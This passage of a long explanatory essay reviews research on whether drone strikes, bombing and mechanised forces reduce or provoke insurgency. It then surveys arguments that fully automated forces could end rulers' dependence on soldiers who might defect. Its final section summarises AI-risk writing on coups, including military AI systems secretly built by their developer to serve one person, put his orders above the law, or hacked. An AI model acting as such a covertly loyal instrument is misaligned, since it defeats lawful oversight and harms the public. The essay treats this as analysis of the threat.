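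The study covers only strikes in North Waziristan, over the 442 weeks from July 2008 to the end of 2016. Saeed and Spagat counted only suicide bombings, the favoured weapon of the groups the CIA was targeting, because other kinds of violence often have local causes unrelated to drones. They estimate that each strike caused about 0.4 extra suicide bombings across Pakistan in the same week and at least one within a month. They attribute 27% to 33% of all suicide bombings in the period to drone strikes. For strikes that killed a militant leader, they estimate 2.8 extra bombings in the same week, but this figure is much less certain.

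Most of the extra bombings happened between 100 and 300 kilometres from North Waziristan. Saeed and Spagat found no effect beyond 400 kilometres, a radius that includes Islamabad and several large cities in Punjab. They argue that studies limited to the tribal areas and nearby districts would miss much of this reaction. A bomber who wants to hurt the Pakistani state has good reason to attack where its police, soldiers and ministries are.

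Saeed and Spagat predict strikes mostly from the closure of the base, which, unlike changes in cloud cover, happened only once. It therefore splits the data into a period before November 2011 and a period after. If something else made suicide bombings rarer after that date, such as the death of bin Laden six months earlier, the drop can be mistaken for an effect of fewer strikes. Saeed and Spagat reduce this risk by giving 2011, 2012, 2013 and Pakistan's main military offensives their own baselines. They do not give every year its own baseline, which is the check that the wind instrument failed.

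Saeed and Spagat's main figures also don't fit together. Their data contain about 297 strikes and 407 suicide bombings. If every strike caused at least one bombing, strikes caused at least 73% of the bombings, more than twice the share they report. Their full four-week estimate of about 1.6 bombings per strike implies about 475 bombings, more than took place. The reported share of 27% to 33% matches the one-week estimate, which is at least arithmetically possible. Strikes often came in clusters, so the estimates for longer periods probably also include the effects of other strikes in the same cluster.

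### What happens when a leader dies

A drone strike may fail to kill a militant leader for reasons unrelated to his group, such as his having just left the house or recovering from his wounds. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) treats these failures as a natural experiment. If luck decides which leaders survive, the groups whose leaders survived show what would have happened to the other groups without the killing.

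Rigterink reviewed 443 reports of strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015 and found 137 aimed at a named leader. Because such reports tend to exaggerate the importance of the dead, she kept only the 45 strikes on people whom Stanford's Mapping Militants Project independently lists as leaders. Fifteen of these strikes killed the leader and 30 did not. The hits and misses were similar in almost everything she could measure, including the groups involved, the places and earlier military operations, but later strikes hit more often. She therefore used fixed effects for groups and months, and compared the change in a group's attacks after a hit with the change after a miss.

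Attacks were 47.7% higher in the second month after a hit, 70.3% higher in the third and 52.5% higher in the sixth. The estimates for the other three months were also positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Rigterink found no effect beyond the seventh month. There was no detectable change after a miss, when groups carried out an average of seven attacks a month. The percentages come from a model of the logarithm of attacks, so the third-month coefficient of 0.533 corresponds to e^0.533, or about 1.70 times as many attacks.

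Her explanation is that leaders restrain their followers. A leader who has been in a group for years knows that the group loses support when it kills civilians, while a young fighter may want revenge, loot or promotion. Al-Qaeda's leaders repeatedly told their branches to kill fewer Muslim civilians. To enforce such orders, a leader has to send messages and punish people who disobey, and both expose him to surveillance. His successor usually has less authority. He has also just seen his predecessor killed after communicating too much, so he may stay hidden and let the fighters do as they like.

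Other theories also predict more attacks after a leader's death, so Rigterink tested what else each of them implies:

| Explanation | What should follow a leader's death | What Rigterink found |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters escape control | More attacks on civilians, more unclaimed attacks, splits and infighting, and a larger effect in centralised groups | Evidence for each |
| The group switches to easier attacks | More failures, fewer victims per attack, fewer attacks on hard targets | No evidence |
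| The group shows its strength or takes revenge | Rapid attacks, more claimed attacks, more attacks on military and American targets | More claimed attacks and attacks on military targets, but no general rush and no increase against Americans |
| Civilian deaths cause a backlash | More attacks after strikes that kill civilians | No evidence |

The unclaimed attacks in particular suggest that leaders lost control of their followers. A group that wants to prove its strength or avenge its leader should claim responsibility, whereas a leader whose men have bombed a market against his wishes would prefer to say nothing. The splits and infighting also fit a loss of control much better than a deliberate campaign, although infighting was rare and the evidence on it is weak. But claimed attacks rose in the month a leader died, which looks more like a show of strength. Both could be happening, with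 leaders ordering some reprisals and followers carrying out others on their own.

The misses also count against anger as the explanation. If anger over bystander deaths drove the increase, attacks should have risen after misses too, since misses killed about five to seven civilians on average, compared with one or two for hits. With so few strikes, though, this difference in deaths could be chance.

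The main result is fragile, however, because it rests on only 15 deaths, six of them in al-Qaeda, and on counting attacks by al-Qaeda's foreign branches as its own. The central organisation carried out only 30 attacks in the period, while the branch in the Arabian Peninsula carried out 907 and the one in Iraq 637. When Rigterink counted only the central organisation and its South Asian branch, the effect disappeared. She argues that the branches belong in the count because leaders in Pakistan tried to direct them and because the strikes were partly meant to disrupt them. But she also notes that the Iraqi branch ignored orders to stop beheadings, which suggests that the leaders in Pakistan had little control over it for the strikes to weaken.

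The increase also took place almost entirely outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. Attacks in Pakistan did not rise, and they fell in one of the six months. Saeed and Spagat cite Rigterink as agreeing that killing leaders backfires, but they find the extra violence in Pakistan, where she finds none. Her study is better evidence that killing leaders can unsettle a worldwide network than that it stirs up resistance where the missiles land. Militants feared drones before both hits and misses, so comparing the two can't measure the effect of that fear, as she acknowledges.

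### Air strikes in Afghanistan

Jason Lyall's *Bombing to Lose?* (2017), which covers Afghanistan, is the largest study to find that air power increases insurgent violence. Lyall, a political scientist, used US Air Force records from 2006 to 2011 of nearly 23,000 air strikes and "shows of force", in which aircraft threaten an area without bombing it. He matched bombed locations with similar unbombed ones and found that insurgents attacked more often around the bombed ones for at least 90 days. Civilian casualties explained little of the increase. Lyall concluded that insurgents were protecting their reputation for standing up to a stronger enemy, which they need to keep villagers obeying them.

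Thousands of strikes give a much firmer statistical result than 15 dead leaders. But matching can correct only for differences that the researcher has measured. Aircraft often bomb places where soldiers are already fighting, and some of those fights would have continued without the strikes. Most of the strikes also came from crewed aircraft. Insurgents in that war could easily respond by attacking the tens of thousands of foreign troops on the ground, whereas there were no American troops to attack in Waziristan.

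Bubna (2013), in *Changing the Course of War through Targeted Aerial Strikes*, reports a more mixed result for the same country in 2008 and 2009. Air strikes limited simpler insurgent attacks but did not reverse the growth of more sophisticated ones. That would make sense if strikes scared off occasional fighters while committed fighters adapted.

### Why strikes might provoke attacks, and what automation could change

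These studies agree more about whether strikes increase violence than about why. Mahmood and Jetter attribute the violence to public anger, Rigterink to fighters whom nobody controls, and Lyall to insurgents who want to look undefeated. The cause matters for automation because more accurate targeting would help with some of these problems and worsen others.

Anger over bystander deaths is the easiest kind to reduce. By New America's count, which Saeed and Spagat reproduce, strikes in Pakistan killed an average of 2.4 to 2.9 civilians each under Bush and about 0.4 to 0.5 under Obama. Yet total civilian deaths rose slightly, from between 116 and 137 to between 129 and 162, because Obama ordered seven times as many strikes. Automation could likewise fail to reduce total civilian deaths if it makes each strike less likely to kill bystanders but also makes strikes much cheaper and easier to order.

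Many of the added strikes were signature strikes, which target unidentified people whose behaviour seems to fit that of militants. They are the closest precedent for letting software choose targets by pattern, and researchers disagree about their effect on civilians. Mahmood and Jetter think signature strikes put civilians at greater risk. Saeed and Spagat suggest that the long observation before each strike saved civilian lives, while the CIA killed more low-ranking fighters and fewer leaders per strike.

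The accuracy of strikes also depends on the rules for carrying them out. The United States relaxed its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan in 2017. Crawford, in *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020*, calculates that the number of civilians killed by US-led strikes rose by 330% between the last year of the Obama administration and the last full year of data under Trump, although the aircraft and sensors had not become worse. A government that automates its strikes still sets the level of confidence required to fire and the number of bystanders the system may kill, and it can loosen those limits across a whole country at once.

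Even accurate strikes can cause anger. Mahmood and Jetter suggest that Pakistanis may have reacted more strongly because a foreign power was violating their country's sovereignty, which a perfectly accurate strike would also do. A government that used the same system against rebels at home might cause less resentment, although relatives of the dead would know whom to blame.

Anger leads to recruitment only if the angry person can find a group that will take him. Automated surveillance could make that harder by watching known militants and following anyone who contacts them. But by Kalyvas's logic, strikes that often killed those who had stayed out of the fight would drive people towards the armed groups. If Saeed and Spagat are right that most of the extra bombings happened 100 to 300 kilometres from the strikes, a government would have to watch the cities where strikes cause outrage as well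 as the mountains where it carries them out.

More accurate targeting would probably weaken leaders' control over their fighters even further. Rigterink's results suggest that attacks rise because drones kill leaders, so a system that rarely missed would leave more fighters with no one to restrain them. If machines could also trace every message, the leaders who survived would be those who gave the fewest orders. They would be poor partners for a peace deal because their fighters might not obey it. The Pakistani Taliban's leader, Hakimullah Mehsud, was reportedly ready for peace talks when a drone killed him in 2013. His group then split over whether to negotiate, and its attacks surged.

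A government could avoid some of this by leaving restrained leaders alive and targeting the fighters who defy them, but it would need to understand the group's internal politics. It could also try to kill fighters as fast as leaders, so that few remained to exploit the lack of discipline. That would take far more strikes, and most targets would be harder to identify than a well-known commander.

Making strikes more accurate does not reduce a group's wish to prove that it has survived. The group may feel more need to retaliate after a more impressive strike, and a single bomb in a crowded city is often enough to show that it still can. Automation helps here only if it can prevent the retaliation, which means finding a bomber who may have had no contact with the group's leaders for months.

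## The view that machines cannot replace control on the ground

The people most likely to know about such a bomber are his neighbours. Some may want to report him, but his friends may kill anyone who does. Kalyvas thinks informers need protection, which usually means soldiers or police who are still there at night. An aircraft can kill the man an informer names, and a camera can film his friends coming for revenge, but neither can stop them from reaching the informer.

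People who hold this view can accept that strikes kill leaders and frighten the rest, but they expect resistance to return because nobody controls the place it came from. In the Strategic Studies Institute's *The Effectiveness of Drone Strikes in Counterinsurgency and Counterterrorism Campaigns* (2013), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh calls drones "rather poor substitutes" for traditional counterinsurgency, because they can punish militants but can't protect civilians or strengthen a government's authority. The foreword adds that drones appeal most where governments can't send people, as in several African campaigns today, but those are also the places where governments have the fewest informants to tell them whom to strike.

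Walsh (2018) also presents the opposing argument in *Is Technology the Answer?* that drones offer many of the advantages of ground forces without deploying soldiers. Governments have hoped for something like this for a century.

### Bombers over Iraq and sensors in Laos

Britain put down a large revolt in Iraq in 1920 at great expense. Winston Churchill, who became colonial secretary the next year, backed a plan to hold the country mainly with aircraft, and in October 1922 the Royal Air Force took command there with eight squadrons. If a tribe sheltered rebels or refused to pay its taxes, aircraft dropped a warning and then bombed its villages and herds until its leaders gave in. The air force cost far less than the army's garrison had, and Britain controlled Iraq until independence in 1932.

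The aircraft had substantial help on the ground, however. Britain also had armoured cars, some infantry and several thousand locally recruited soldiers, and it built up an Iraqi army and police. RAF intelligence officers lived in the provinces and told the pilots which village belonged to whom. In 1923 one of them, John Glubb, mapped the villages of a tribe near the lower Euphrates before the RAF bombed them. The historian James Corum argued in *The Myth of Air Control* (2000) that air force officers later exaggerated what aircraft had achieved on their own. For example, the RAF repeatedly bombed the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud, but ground troops still had to take his capital, Sulaymaniyah, more than once before he finally gave up in 1931.

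Britain also bombed rebellious tribes in Waziristan, as Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) note in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*. In 1925 the RAF, acting without the army, attacked Mahsud tribesmen there for nearly two months until they accepted terms. In 1937 Britain had tens of thousands of soldiers in Waziristan fighting a revolt led by a cleric, the Faqir of Ipi.

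In the 1960s the United States tried to do with sensors what Glubb had done on horseback. Its aircraft dropped some 20,000 microphones and vibration detectors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle roads through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South. The sensors sent radio signals to aircraft overhead, which relayed them to a computer centre in Thailand. Analysts there could work out a convoy's speed from the order in which the sensors went off, predict where it would be a few minutes later and direct bombers to that spot. The programme, Igloo White, cost about $1 billion a year. In 1969 General William Westmoreland, the army's chief of staff, predicted that computers and automated fire control would let future armies find and target an enemy almost instantly.

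The Ho Chi Minh Trail should have been an easy place to try automated surveillance and strikes, since it had few civilians and trucks are loud. But the analysts in Thailand couldn't see what the bombs had hit. In 1971 Senate staff reported that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks in a year than the US embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam. North Vietnamese troops learned to fool some of the sensors, and in the spring of 1972 they invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery, some of which had come down the trail.

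A modern drone films its own strikes, so it would give a much better count of the trucks. It is harder to find out from the air whether bombing has led a village to support the government.

### What a rounding rule revealed about bombing in Vietnam

From July 1969, American district advisers in South Vietnam answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet, and a computer turned the answers into a single grade. The Air Force considered this grade, among other factors, when it planned its bombing. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used an arbitrary step in the calculation to separate the effects of the bombing from the reasons for it.

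The computer worked out the grade as follows:

1. It divided the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it began by treating the hamlet as equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure).
2. It adjusted these probabilities after each answer, using Bayes's rule. If A hamlets gave a certain answer twice as often as B hamlets, that answer doubled the odds of A against B.
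3. It gave an A five points, a B four and so on down to one, and took the average weighted by the probabilities. A hamlet with a 45% chance of being an A and a 55% chance of being a B scored 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 4 = 4.45.
4. It rounded this to the nearest whole number. A score of 4.45 became a 4, while 4.55 became a 5.
5. It combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until one was left. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 made a 4.

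Military planners saw only the final grade for each hamlet, so two almost identical hamlets could get different grades. The cut-offs were largely arbitrary, because the probabilities came from a survey of officers who disagreed widely with one another. Dell and Querubin rebuilt the unrounded scores from old data tapes and from probability tables they found in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington.

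They then compared hamlets just below a cut-off with hamlets just above one. The two groups were similar before the computer graded them, but afterwards the Air Force was significantly more likely to bomb those just below. Falling below a cut-off therefore works as an instrumental variable for bombing, much as cloud cover does for drone strikes.

Suppose aircraft bomb 30% of the hamlets just below a cut-off and 20% of those just above it, and guerrilla squads later operate in 43% of the hamlets below and 40% of those above. Then raising the share of hamlets bombed by 10 percentage points raised the share with squads by 3 points, so bombing a hamlet raised its chance of having a squad by 3 ÷ 10, or 30 points.

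This method works only if the grades affected hamlets through bombing alone. Dell and Querubin found no evidence that commanders systematically used the grades to place ground troops. In a 1969 trial, the computer produced grades but nobody passed them on to planners, and falling below a cut-off made no difference.

They estimated what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount:

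| Outcome | Change in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political organisation is active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | −16 |
| Residents take part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

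These effects are large, given that only 38% of the villages in the sample had a guerrilla squad. Bombing a hamlet also lowered its security, and so its next grade, which made further bombing more likely. A program that chooses targets partly by the level of unrest could repeat this loop unless it can identify unrest caused by its own strikes.

American bombing in Vietnam was very inaccurate by today's standards. Half the bombs from an F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target. The estimates also cover only the bombing that depended on the grade. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade. The results therefore apply to strikes that commanders order with little information. Dell and Querubin think such strikes are most likely when an air war speeds up and intelligence doesn't keep pace. Automation could easily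 produce that situation, since building more drones is simpler than finding out more about a village.

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas had studied the same war with a weaker method, but they measured an outcome closer to pacification. For more than 10,000 hamlets, they looked at who was in control in December 1969 and whether aircraft had bombed within two kilometres in September. Among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74% of those bombed were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51% of the others. A study that counted attacks might have missed this, because insurgents have little reason to attack a village they already run.

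Aircraft bombed Viet Cong hamlets about ten times as often as government ones, so the bombed hamlets may have been harder to win back even without the bombing. To deal with this, Kocher and colleagues used control in July and August as instruments for bombing in September, while holding control in September constant. Dell and Querubin object that past Viet Cong activity is unlikely to be a valid instrument, since a hamlet's history can affect later Viet Cong activity there in many ways besides bombing. The objection is a good one, but Dell and Querubin's own study avoids the problem and finds an effect in the same direction.

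Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two American commands. On one side, the US Marines built schools and clinics and put small units into villages to live and work with local militias, while on the other the Army relied on heavy firepower and large raids. The Viet Cong were less likely to be present in hamlets just inside the Marines' area and attacked them less, and people there thought better of both the Americans and their own government. The Marines' aid programmes may explain some of this, and the two services differed in other ways, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from living in the villages.

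### Armies with more machines and fewer people on foot

The Marines' approach was unusual for a modern army. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. They found that great powers won about 81% of those before the First World War and 40% of those after it, while other states' share fell from 80% to 33%.

Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation for the difficulty modern armies have in defeating insurgents. A nineteenth-century army took most of its food, water and fodder from the people around it, often by force. This was brutal, but it taught soldiers who ran each village and who hated whom. A modern army imports supplies such as fuel, spare parts and fast food. Its soldiers live on large, isolated bases, and many of them spend their time operating and repairing vehicles. They therefore learn little about the local population, a problem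 Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation". Residents also notice that the soldiers don't share the risks they are asking civilians to take.

Much else changed after 1918, including the spread of nationalism and the growth of mass media. But Lyall and Wilson found that more mechanised armies also did worse than less mechanised ones within the same decade. After 1945, states that used helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while states without them won 41 of 103. That comparison probably overstates the harm from helicopters, because governments are more likely to send them to wars that are already going badly.

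Lyall and Wilson examined their explanation more closely by comparing two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division, which had one vehicle for every ten soldiers, did worse than the 101st Air Assault Division, which had one for every 68. But the 101st also had more helicopters, 161 against 96. If the comparison is fair, having aircraft did less harm than having too few soldiers on foot.

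Some soldiers think mechanisation is not to blame. *Troops or Tanks?* (Van Wie and Walden, 2022) argues that how a unit uses its equipment matters more than how much it has. Van Wie's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes an American tank brigade that arrived in Ramadi, Iraq, in 2006, when insurgents held most of the city. The brigade used its armour to clear them out, then set up 12 outposts among the residents and sent out more foot patrols. Violence fell steadily over nine months. Local sheikhs were turning against al-Qaeda at the same time, which must have helped. Van Wie also reports that armoured units in Iraq caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot, perhaps because soldiers behind armour had more time to decide whether to shoot. *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl, 2023) found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed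 in conflicts from 1989 to 2016.

These findings weaken the claim that machines themselves cause defeat, but not the case for keeping troops on the ground, because the tank crews in Ramadi succeeded by getting out of their tanks and staying in the city.

### Arrests and killings in Israel

Soldiers on the ground can also arrest people. Suicide bombings in Israel increased until March 2002, then fell steeply until the end of 2003. Israel was using both targeted killings and preventive arrests, and in *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?*, Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues (2005) tried to determine which had caused the decline.

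In Kaplan and colleagues' model, the rate of bombings depends on the "terror stock", the number of people available to plan and carry them out. An arrest or a killing reduces this stock by one, but it may also cause others to join. If killing one man brings in two recruits, the stock grows by one. When they fitted the model to three years of data, they estimated that killings brought in enough recruits to increase bombings. Preventive arrests seemed more responsible for the decline in bombings. Surprisingly, recruitment was linked to the deaths of suspected terrorists but not to those of Palestinian civilians.

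Recruitment in this model is inferred from later bombings, so the killings may have provoked existing members instead of attracting new ones. *Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel* (Kaplan, Mintz and Mishal, 2006) found the same pattern with a different model. But *The Shape of Things to Come?* (Jaeger and Paserman, 2009) found that killing Palestinian leaders reduced actual violence. It also estimated that intended Palestinian violence rose with the number of targeted killings when there were few of them, and fell when there were many. Researchers therefore disagree about the effect of the killings, though Jaeger and Paserman's result is not evidence against the arrests.

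Arrests may have worked better partly because prisoners can answer questions, but they also depended on control on the ground. In the spring of 2002 the Israeli army moved back into most of the Palestinian cities in the West Bank, which gave its soldiers access to suspects' homes that they had previously lacked. Israel began building its barrier around the West Bank the same year, so arrests may not deserve all the credit for the decline. Palestinian resistance continued in other forms, and neither tactic pacified the territories in the longer run.

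### Twenty for every thousand

Military planners often assume that controlling a population takes 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, popularised the figure in 1995 using past operations such as Britain's in Malaya and Northern Ireland. The US Army and Marine Corps included it in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual but warned that the ratio depends heavily on the situation.

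For a country of ten million people, the rule gives:

10,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 200,000 personnel

If an occupier must keep 200,000 soldiers in the country, supplies all of them itself, and has each soldier spend one year in three abroad, it needs 600,000 soldiers in total, which is more than the whole active US Army.

The rule that counterinsurgents need 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants predicts outcomes poorly. In 1969 the United States and South Vietnam had about 1.4 million troops among some 17 million people, or more than 80 per 1,000, and they lost. France had about 40 per 1,000 in Algeria and left in 1962. In *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 campaigns since the First World War and found that larger forces tended to do somewhat better, but that no threshold reliably separated success from failure.

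The ratio also depends on which population it includes. If 20,000 troops fight a rebellion in one province with 500,000 people, there are 40 troops per 1,000 people in the province but only 2 per 1,000 in a country of ten million. Under the rule, a soldier who never leaves the base also counts the same as one who patrols a market every day. Cameras and drones presumably let each officer cover more ground, but nobody has established how many police officers a drone is equivalent to.

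### Shelling in Chechnya and victories by brute force

Most of the evidence so far suggests that crude force from a distance backfires, but Russia's war in Chechnya is the best evidence that it can work. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, compared villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it didn't. After the shelling, insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Deadlier or more destructive shelling did not provoke more attacks.

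The comparison is unusually good because the Russians often fired at random intervals without any sign of the enemy. Lyall, quoted in Good Authority's *Hangover treatments*, attributes 29% of the shelling from Russia's main base to drunken soldiers, who are unlikely to have picked villages where insurgent attacks were about to decline anyway.

Lyall suggests that shelling can turn villagers against the rebels. If the rebels can't protect a village and their presence draws fire, its residents may ask them to leave or go over to the government. Kalyvas's logic implies the opposite, that people who can't save themselves by obeying will join the rebels. Kocher and colleagues think both can be true. Villagers can save themselves from shelling only by acting together against the rebels. This may have been possible in Chechnya, where the rebels were local and loosely organised, but the Viet Cong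 had a party hierarchy and could call on help from outside. Kocher and colleagues also point out that Lyall counted attacks instead of measuring control, and attacks can fall because the rebels have won.

Chechnya is also a poor example of war from a distance, because Russia had tens of thousands of soldiers there and recruited a Chechen force that included many former rebels. In a later study, *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010), Lyall found about 40% fewer attacks after sweeps by pro-Russian Chechens than after similar sweeps by Russians alone. The Chechens knew the families and could tell which threats would work.

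Other governments have won by making it impossible for rebels to live among civilians. In the Boer War, Britain burned farms and put Boer women and children in camps, where tens of thousands died. Italy interned roughly 100,000 people in eastern Libya and ended the revolt there in the early 1930s. Guatemala's army massacred villagers in the 1980s and forced the survivors to join patrols against the guerrillas. These campaigns show that a power can pacify a population that hates it without identifying each rebel. But they took large numbers of soldiers to round people up and guard the camps.

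Bombing might partly replace control on the ground by driving people off the land. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that American bombing was winning the Vietnam War by forcing peasants to flee to cities, where the government was stronger. Dell and Querubin found at most limited migration away from bombed hamlets. But a Viet Cong official in one Mekong Delta province said that frightened people moved to government camps even though they hated the Americans, which shrank the guerrillas' safe areas. Even there, someone had to run the camps. A ruler who needs nothing from the population might settle for an empty countryside, but would still have to deal with the people who left it.

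Quiet imposed by force can also end suddenly. Syria's government had recaptured most of the country's large cities by 2018 through bombing, sieges and the help of foreign ground forces. In late 2024 the rebels attacked again, much of the Syrian army refused to fight, and the government fell in less than two weeks.

### Whether robots could provide presence

Aircraft can't search a house, escort a witness or hold a prisoner, but a robot on the ground might eventually do all three. Ukraine already uses remotely operated ground vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and attack Russian positions. In July 2025 one of its brigades said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. Those soldiers wore uniforms, held a known position and wanted to surrender. Policing a market is much harder, because nearly everyone in it is a civilian and a robot would have to deal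 with arguments, children and people who don't understand its instructions.

If robots could manage this, fewer people would be needed. Suppose the 200,000 personnel in the example above are each on duty for eight hours a day, for a total of 1.6 million hours daily. If each robot worked 20 hours a day, 80,000 robots could cover the same hours. But if every four robots needed one technician, they would still require 20,000 people, probably on guarded bases far from the population. This is Lyall and Wilson's problem again, and it would disappear only if machines could also do the repairs and deliver the supplies.

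It is less obvious whether civilians would trust a robot to protect them. Lyall and Wilson think soldiers earn trust by sharing the residents' risks, and a robot has no life to lose. But insurgents often win by killing enough foreign soldiers that voters demand a withdrawal. An informer who remembers the fall of Kabul might reasonably prefer robot guards, if they protect him well, because voters would not mourn their losses.

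People may also need less protection to inform than they once did. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann, in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where mobile phone coverage expanded. One likely reason is that residents could report insurgents without being seen talking to a soldier. But people also denounce neighbours over debts, land and old quarrels, as Kalyvas found in many civil wars. A police officer who has spent years in a town may know that an informer owes money to the man he is accusing of being a bomber. A robot that acted on the tip without knowing this would kill the accused man for the informer, and other residents would soon learn to use it the same way.

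A garrison of robots that overcame these problems would still be control on the ground, so it wouldn't prove Kalyvas wrong. But it would remove the need for tens of thousands of willing soldiers and police, a need that has always limited rulers and occupiers.

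## The view that full automation would remove the old limits on repression

Rulers have depended on soldiers and police who could refuse to carry out repression. In early 1979 the Shah of Iran's army was among the largest in the Middle East, and the monarchy collapsed when the army's generals declared themselves neutral. Several writers on artificial intelligence think full automation would end this dependence. If they are right, the record of bombers, drones and garrisons is a poor guide to what a ruler could do with full automation, because in every past case people had to pass on the orders, maintain the aircraft and guard the prisoners.

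The argument rests on four claims: machines do not defect, a handful of people can command them, they can watch everyone at once, and the ruler loses no lives when they are destroyed. Any of these could be true without the others. Robots might obey every order and still need thousands of technicians, and a camera network that covered everyone would be of little use to a ruler whose police had deserted.

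### Where the four claims come from

Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, made an early version of the first claim in 2016 on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. She started from a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, in which a leader stays in office by satisfying a "winning coalition" of supporters he cannot do without. A dictator's coalition usually includes generals and police chiefs, whom he rewards with money, status and favours. He does not have to reward autonomous weapons. Roff added that a leader who had such weapons might stop rewarding the coalition and frighten its members into supporting him instead.

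Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe two ways in which security forces restrain a government. If it does too much harm to the people from whom it recruits, its own forces might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Soldiers and officers can also refuse an order, individually or as a whole organisation. Replacing them with machines would remove the first restraint, because machines have no relatives among the protesters, and also the second if the machines always obeyed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise expect that a dictator with a fully loyal force of drones and robots could put down uprisings without the supporters dictators need today.

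The claim that a handful of people could command such a force comes mainly from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, so even a small coup needs a thousand or more people to take part and many others to do nothing. Davidson and colleagues think one person could stage a coup without any of these people if military AI systems put his orders above the law, if their developer had secretly built them to serve him, or if he hacked them. They are writing about robots that can fully replace soldiers, which no army has yet, and AI that surpasses top human experts.

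Watching everyone used to take enormous numbers of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and more than 170,000 informers. Roff imagined weapons linked to systems that track people's movements, faces and social media. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any real pressure on the government. Machines might also be cheap enough to use for strikes as widely as for surveillance. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. Their calculation covers only storage, and a ruler with that many drones would still have to know whom to attack.

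The claim about losses comes from debates about war. Roff cites Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who argued that autonomous weapons would protect the soldiers of the side that used them, and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who feared that states would go to war more often if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. The same point applies to repression, especially for an occupier whose voters care about military deaths. A reader who commented on Roff's post suggested a less obvious advantage. Police officers sometimes shoot because they fear for their lives, and a dead protester can become a powerful symbol. A robot can let people throw stones at it without shooting back. A force with no officers at risk might therefore put down protests with less bloodshed, which would give the opposition less to rally around.

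### What defection does for a resistance movement

The first claim is easier to test against history than the others, because many rulers have found out whether their soldiers would shoot. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a regime, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out the regime's orders on a large scale. Among campaigns that the government met with violence, such defections more than quadrupled the chance of success.

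Loyal machines would not necessarily cut a movement's chances to a quarter. Soldiers often abandon a ruler because they see that he is losing, so their defection is partly a result of the movement's strength. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only once, in its peak year, so their data can't show whether soldiers defected before or after the ruler began to lose. Some movements also win without defection, through strikes, boycotts or bargaining with the ruler's allies, although it is disputed how well strikes would work against a ruler who no longer needed people's labour.

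The data have also drawn heavy criticism. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-ran the main models from Chenoweth and Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the finding that nonviolence works better. Researchers can easily miss such campaigns, because a peaceful movement that the police crush in its first week rarely makes the news. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book had misreported some results and saw no clear basis in the data for a large nonviolent advantage. Chenoweth posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

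This dispute is about whether peaceful methods work better than violent ones, and defection could matter a great deal whatever the answer. Leaving out these campaigns may even have made defection look less important than it is. Police who crushed a movement in its first week presumably obeyed their orders, so adding such movements would add failures without defection and strengthen the link between defection and success.

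Peaceful protest does not always win soldiers over. Stephan and Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns had no significant effect on defections, though they had expected them to cause more than violent ones. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think earlier measures lumped together different kinds of disloyalty. They found that soldiers were more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support when facing nonviolent campaigns, and more likely to desert or change sides when facing violent ones.

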